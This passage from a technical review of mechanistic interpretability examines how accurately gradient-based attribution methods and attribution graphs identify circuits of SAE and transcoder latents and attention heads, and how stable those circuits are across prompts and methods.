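For adjacent layers, estimating may not be worthwhile, because measuring the exact change requires rerunning only the one block between the two SAEs. For 48 edits at a single token on an A100 GPU, Li's margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds and exact recomputation took 2.93. The margin graph can reuse its derivatives for further edits at the same token, but on the A100 it was still slower at 768 edits, the most Li tried. On an Apple M4, it became faster at 192 edits. Li advises anyone who needs only the changed activations to recompute them.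 The graph is still useful as a description, because it splits each latent's score into contributions from earlier latents, which a rerun doesn't do.

### A negative result on GPT-2

Even an accurate edge may explain very little. In a LessWrong post, David describes a project that rebuilt the method of Marks and colleagues for GPT-2 Small, including the edges and the subtraction of indirect paths. The aim was to fully explain why the model chose a particular next word on ordinary prompts.

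David took five prompts and looked at the latent with the largest estimated effect on each prediction. That latent promoted the model's top prediction in only two cases. It promoted closing parentheses after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", it promoted various surnames that go with Michael. David doesn't count this as a success, though it is arguably close.

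The edges into the two successful latents were no more helpful. Of the three strongest upstream latents that David lists for each, two had no clear meaning and one responded to casual exclamations. The two lists shared some latents, although the prompts have nothing in common. David concludes that approximations made separately at each layer can't be chained into a full explanation.

David used only five prompts and judged the circuits by reading them, without comparing individual edges with ablations. The edges might have been wrong, or right but uninteresting. The method estimated the effect of zero ablation, so it would also pick up latents that matter on almost any prompt, and these could well appear in unrelated circuits. Using contrasting prompts might have removed them. The result is better evidence that these circuits are hard to read than that the gradient estimates are inaccurate.

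### Making the edges linear

David contrasts this failure with the attribution graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) built for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt feed into one another and into the output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025, *Circuit-Tracer*) have since released a library for finding circuits of latents, with an interface that doesn't require writing code.

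The latents in these graphs come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, each latent also contributes to the predicted outputs of all later MLP blocks. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, so connections between latents don't pass through any MLP nonlinearity.

Two other sources of curvature remain, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both at the values they had on the prompt. They also add a fixed error term to each MLP output to make up for what the transcoder gets wrong. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and each latent's encoder score is now a linear function of the earlier latents' activations. The edge from latent s to latent t is

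edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's score with respect to aₛ with everything nonlinear held fixed.

The edges into a latent add up to its score. If a latent has incoming edges of +3, +2 and −1, its score is 4. Removing the source of the +3 would lower the score to 1, which is exact in the frozen model. But the transcoder uses JumpReLU, so the latent's own threshold still applies. If the threshold were 1.5, the latent would switch off and its activation would fall from 4 to 0.

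Marks and colleagues try to approximate what the real model does when a latent changes. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute exact edges for a simpler model, so any inaccuracy comes from the differences between that model and the real one.

### What the frozen model leaves out

The graphs show what information attention moves between tokens but not why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" token. The head attends to that token because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current one, but the graph doesn't show this. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the letter B reaching the output but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen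 and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

A graph of active latents also omits latents that are inactive because other latents suppress them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people suppress latents that represent being unable to answer, and this suppression helps determine whether the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for latents that would become active after a single ablation. Li's margin graph makes this kind of prediction for TopK SAEs.

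Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error term stops there. When one request for malware was disguised with erratic capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so it was impossible to trace where the model's refusal came from.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

The graphs describe a substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues checked them by changing latents in the original model. In their case studies, they grouped latents with similar roles, set each latent in a group to the negative of its normal activation, and looked at the effect on later groups and on the output. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for a final digit of 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as the graph implied.

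These tests are fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues changed whole groups of latents, mostly checked the direction of the effects, and usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They also held the attention weights fixed, so the case studies can't reveal effects that come from changes in attention.

A broader test compared pairs of latents. For each pair, Ameisen and colleagues computed an influence score that combines all the paths from one latent to the other, and compared it with the effect of ablating the earlier latent on the later one's activation. To get the influence scores, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

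A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good enough to choose which connections to test, but it measures only how well the scores order the connections. The scores also use absolute values, so two paths that cancel each other count as two strong influences.

The strictest test compared the downstream effects of making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, even perfect scaling would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so at this distance most of the error is in the direction and the predicted sizes are about right.

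The errors compound over further layers. The estimated direction gets gradually worse, and the estimated size can be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown too long and the frozen one doesn't.

The fixed error terms may also contribute. Li's chains failed because they dropped the change in the error term between two SAEs. An attribution graph drops it too, because its error nodes have no inputs. The effect should be smaller in the graph, since a transcoder replaces only the MLP outputs and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growing error this omission explains.

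## What do the errors do to a finished circuit?

To build a circuit, researchers score every latent on many prompts, average the scores, keep the latents whose average exceeds a threshold, and test the result by ablating everything else. Many errors don't affect the circuit, because a latent with a badly wrong score can still be on the right side of the threshold. Other errors exclude a latent that the behaviour depends on, and the usual tests don't show which one is missing.

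### From a score to a decision

These five latents are imaginary, and the threshold is 0.1.

| Latent | True average effect | Estimate | Should it be in the circuit? | Is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.12 | 0.09 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.08 | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 | No | No |

The estimate for A is off by 0.25, but this doesn't change the circuit because A stays on the correct side of the threshold. The errors for B and C are only 0.03, but they put both latents on the wrong side. Small errors therefore matter only near the threshold. There are usually many more latents with small effects than with large ones, so lowering the threshold to capture more of the behaviour also puts more latents near it.

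Latent C is a false positive, which a researcher can find by ablating each latent in the circuit separately. B and D are false negatives, which are harder to find because they are among the tens of thousands of latents that the researcher dropped. D is the more serious loss because its true effect is the largest in the table. Saturation or cancelling paths could produce an underestimate of this size. Dropping D also removes all its edges, so the circuit may show two parts of a mechanism without the connection between them.

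A false positive such as C mostly just makes the circuit larger, because keeping it rarely worsens performance. Testing the whole circuit ablates a false negative such as D along with everything else outside the circuit, so performance may drop, but the drop doesn't show that D was responsible.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Marks and colleagues average signed scores over prompts before applying the threshold, which reduces errors that vary randomly. If a latent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low on each prompt, independently across prompts, the error in an average over 100 prompts is typically about 0.01. But if the estimate is 0.05 too low on every prompt, the average is also 0.05 too low, however many prompts there are.

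Kramár and colleagues instead average absolute values, which keeps latents whose true effects change sign from prompt to prompt. But random errors then no longer cancel. A latent with no effect and errors of ±0.1 gets an average absolute score of 0.1, equal to the threshold.

Errors often persist across prompts, at least for components larger than latents. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on test prompts. A component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, and the errors were mostly in the same direction. Guided-AP relies on this pattern to correct average effects, but nobody seems to have checked whether it holds for latents.

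### The agreement circuits

The best-known circuits of latents are those that Marks and colleagues found for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness on sentences they had not used to find it:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's average metric, m(C) is the average after mean-ablating every node outside the circuit C, and m(∅) is the average after mean-ablating every node. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 1.6, the faithfulness is 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out latents that reduce the model's preference for the correct verb.

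Averaged over four sentence structures, latent circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the latent circuits also include SAE error terms, and each error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. Leaving out the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

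Marks and colleagues drew a circuit small enough to label by hand for one sentence structure, in which a clause separates the subject from the verb. With a threshold of 0.1, the circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. This is surprisingly low compared with the result for "fewer than 100 nodes", but that result is an average over structures. The 86 nodes also include some at the embeddings, which can't contribute to the score because the test covers only the later layers.

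Faithfulness could be as low as 0.21 even with accurate estimates. A thousand latents with a true effect of 0.003 each could together contribute about 3 to the metric, and a threshold of 0.1 would correctly drop every one of them. Faithfulness can also be high when the scores are inaccurate, as long as the circuit contains enough of the important nodes. For example, halving every score and the threshold would produce the same circuit. Marks and colleagues don't compare their circuit with one of the same size chosen by exact effects, which would be needed to show how much the errors affected faithfulness.

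The test also skips the first two layers, where the estimates were least reliable. Early latents tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences use different words, so Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards (counting from 0). A missing latent in the first two layers doesn't lower the faithfulness scores, so the scores don't measure how well integrated gradients corrected the early underestimates.

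Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because the scores and the test involve different interventions. Each score estimates the effect of giving one node its value from a contrasting prompt, while the test sets thousands of nodes to their averages at once.

### Missing latents that the tests do and don't catch

Marks and colleagues run a second test to check whether the circuit is complete. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and compute the faithfulness of what remains, which would ideally be 0. They could eliminate the model's performance on the task by ablating only a few nodes, even with every SAE error term left in place. With neuron circuits, they had to ablate hundreds.

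This result doesn't rule out missing latents. Suppose a behaviour involves two latents, and the circuit contains only one of them.

| How the latents work | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 |
| For comparison, a circuit with both | 1 | 0 |

If the behaviour needs both latents, ablating the one in the circuit destroys it. The completeness test then gives a perfect 0, and only the circuit's low faithfulness is a sign that a latent is missing. If either latent is enough, the circuit looks perfectly faithful, and only the completeness test shows that it is missing a latent. Researchers therefore need both scores, though they can't tell from these scores which latent is missing.

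### Ranking errors in attention heads

Nobody seems to have published how often gradient estimates put latents on the wrong side of a threshold. The closest evidence is about attention heads. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute score over prompts, ranked the heads, and compared the ranking with the one from true effects. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of head pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

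| Model and task | Heads | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 384 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 1,024 | 0.41 | 70% |
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 144 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B, John and Mary | 208 | 0.65 | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 208 | 0.72 | 86% |

We can infer little about circuits from these correlations, since most of the pairs consist of two heads that nobody would include. In GPT-2, the estimates put 22% of pairs in the wrong order, but 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects were also in the estimated top 20.

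The missing head must be L4H11, the repeated-name head in layer 4 described earlier. It ranks 27th by estimated effect but 7th by true effect, so any estimated circuit of size 26 or smaller would omit it. It is far from the boundary, unlike latents B and C in the example above. Any threshold between its estimate of 0.174 and its true effect of 0.765 would wrongly exclude it.

Correcting the estimates for curvature confirms that the overall correlation is the wrong measure to watch. Zhang and Wang found that a one-step correction barely changed τ in GPT-2, from 0.568 to 0.567, but increased the number of true top-10 heads in the estimated top 10 from eight to nine. After the correction, the estimated top 20 contained all of the true top-20 heads.

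Rankings from single prompts are much worse. On factual recall, the estimated top five heads included on average 31% of the true top five in Pythia-410M, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in Gemma-2-2B. Yet Gemma-2-2B on factual recall has the highest correlation in the table. The difference is partly because the table uses scores averaged over prompts, which removes some of the error.

These errors might affect circuits of latents less than circuits of heads, since removing one latent is usually a smaller edit than removing one head. But a model has hundreds of thousands of latents and only a few hundred heads, so even a low rate of bad underestimates could leave out many latents that belong in the circuit.

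### Better single effects, better circuits?

Suppose a researcher knew the exact effect Δᵢ of ablating each latent alone. When several latents change together, the change in the metric is

total change = Σ Δᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ + higher-order terms

The second sum runs over every pair of latents, where δᵢ is the edit to latent i and Hᵢⱼ measures how much changing latent i alters the metric's slope with respect to latent j. The first sum includes each latent's own curvature but none of the interactions. Testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, and 10,000 latents form about 50 million pairs. Most of these interactions are presumably tiny, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The redundant latents in an earlier section are an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues warn that low error on individual effects doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

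Zhang and Wang tested the connection on the MIB benchmark, using circuits made of edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from each method's scores and combines the results into two numbers. The performance score measures how much of the model's performance the circuits recover when they keep the edges with the highest signed scores. Higher is better, and values above 1 are possible because these circuits can drop edges that work against the right answer. The distance score measures how far the circuits' behaviour departs from the model's when they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so lower is better.

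In this table, AP is attribution patching, EAP-IG averages gradients over blended prompts, and "5-step" is the curvature correction in five steps.

| Model and task | Performance: AP | EAP-IG | 5-step | Distance: AP | EAP-IG | 5-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, John and Mary | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
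| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, John and Mary | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The five-step scores beat both other methods on both measures in five of the six settings, so more accurate estimates of single effects usually give better circuits. The exception is Gemma-2-2B on the John and Mary task. There, EAP-IG had the best performance score, 3.29 against 2.15, and plain attribution patching had the best distance score, even though the five-step correction had cut the error for the most important heads from 16.5% to 6.6%.

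EAP-IG may have scored high because it changes everything in the model together, so redundant edges share the credit and stay in the circuit. But heads in GPT-2 also back each other up on this task, and the five-step scores did better there. Zhang and Wang don't explain the exception.

The choice between attribution patching and EAP-IG also depends on the measure. In all three Gemma settings, EAP-IG scored better than attribution patching on performance but worse on distance. A researcher looking for the components that produce the right answer might prefer EAP-IG there, while one trying to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, might prefer attribution patching.

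Edin and colleagues designed GIM for components that interact. Zhang and Wang found it worse than attribution patching at picking out single heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM identified 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for attribution patching. These results are a reason not to use GIM to predict the effects of single ablations, but they are not evidence that its circuits are bad.

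### Circuits from different prompts and settings

Even exact effects would not always produce the same circuit from different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it changes with the sample. They first measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. This takes two forward passes for each of about 32,500 edges, or some 65,000 passes per prompt, which was feasible for them only on this model and task. The exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the gradient estimates added further noise.

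To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original one with replacement, and found a circuit from each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also paraphrased prompts, changed the replacement values, and swapped one gradient method for another. They ran these tests on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. When they varied several settings at once on a task about comparing years, they got many different circuits, and no method consistently gave more similar circuits than the others.

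The threshold makes this worse. Suppose 50 edges always pass it and another 60 are so close to it that each passes half the time. Two circuits will then have about 80 edges each and share about 65. Their Jaccard index is 65/95 = 0.68, even though the model and the behaviour are the same.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the instability comes from the estimates. Suppose a latent has a true average effect of 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and the threshold is 0.1. With exact effects on 100 prompts, its measured average falls below the threshold 31% of the time. Adding independent estimation noise with the same standard deviation raises this only to 36%. But if each estimate is also too low by 0.03, the figure rises to about 76%.

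Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes. Resampling would identify edges that appear in only some of the resulting circuits. But if the estimate for a component like L4H11 is too low on nearly every prompt, the circuits would consistently omit it, and resampling would not reveal the error.

Changing the estimation method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. Li and Subramani built circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the same MLP blocks appearing in every circuit. When the circuits were made of neurons, the two methods also agreed poorly, at 0.16, but circuits for different tasks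 had almost nothing in common.

Li and Subramani also tested latents, in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of the latents with a nonzero EAP-IG score. They then calculated how much of a typical prompt's circuit was covered by latents that appeared in at least half of the task's prompts. These shared latents covered 17% on average, with 41% on two-digit addition and 2–5% on logic and science questions. Shared neurons averaged 9%, while shared heads and MLP blocks covered 91–100% on every task. Using SAEs with four times as many latents made little difference on the three tasks where they tried it.

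Li and Subramani didn't compare the single-prompt scores with exact effects, so the low figures for latents could reflect either real differences between prompts or errors in the scores. At least some of the shared latents do matter to their own task, though. On four of the six tasks, ablating the task's own shared latents removed at least 55% of its accuracy, while ablating another task's removed 26–31%.

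On the John and Mary task, by contrast, ablating the 256 shared latents left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of scored latents for each prompt instead lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. But the second ablation is much larger, at roughly 1,100 to 3,100 latents per prompt across their tasks, so some of the drop may be general damage to the model. If their explanation is right, a circuit made only of latents that recur across prompts would omit those that determine the name, even if every score were exact.
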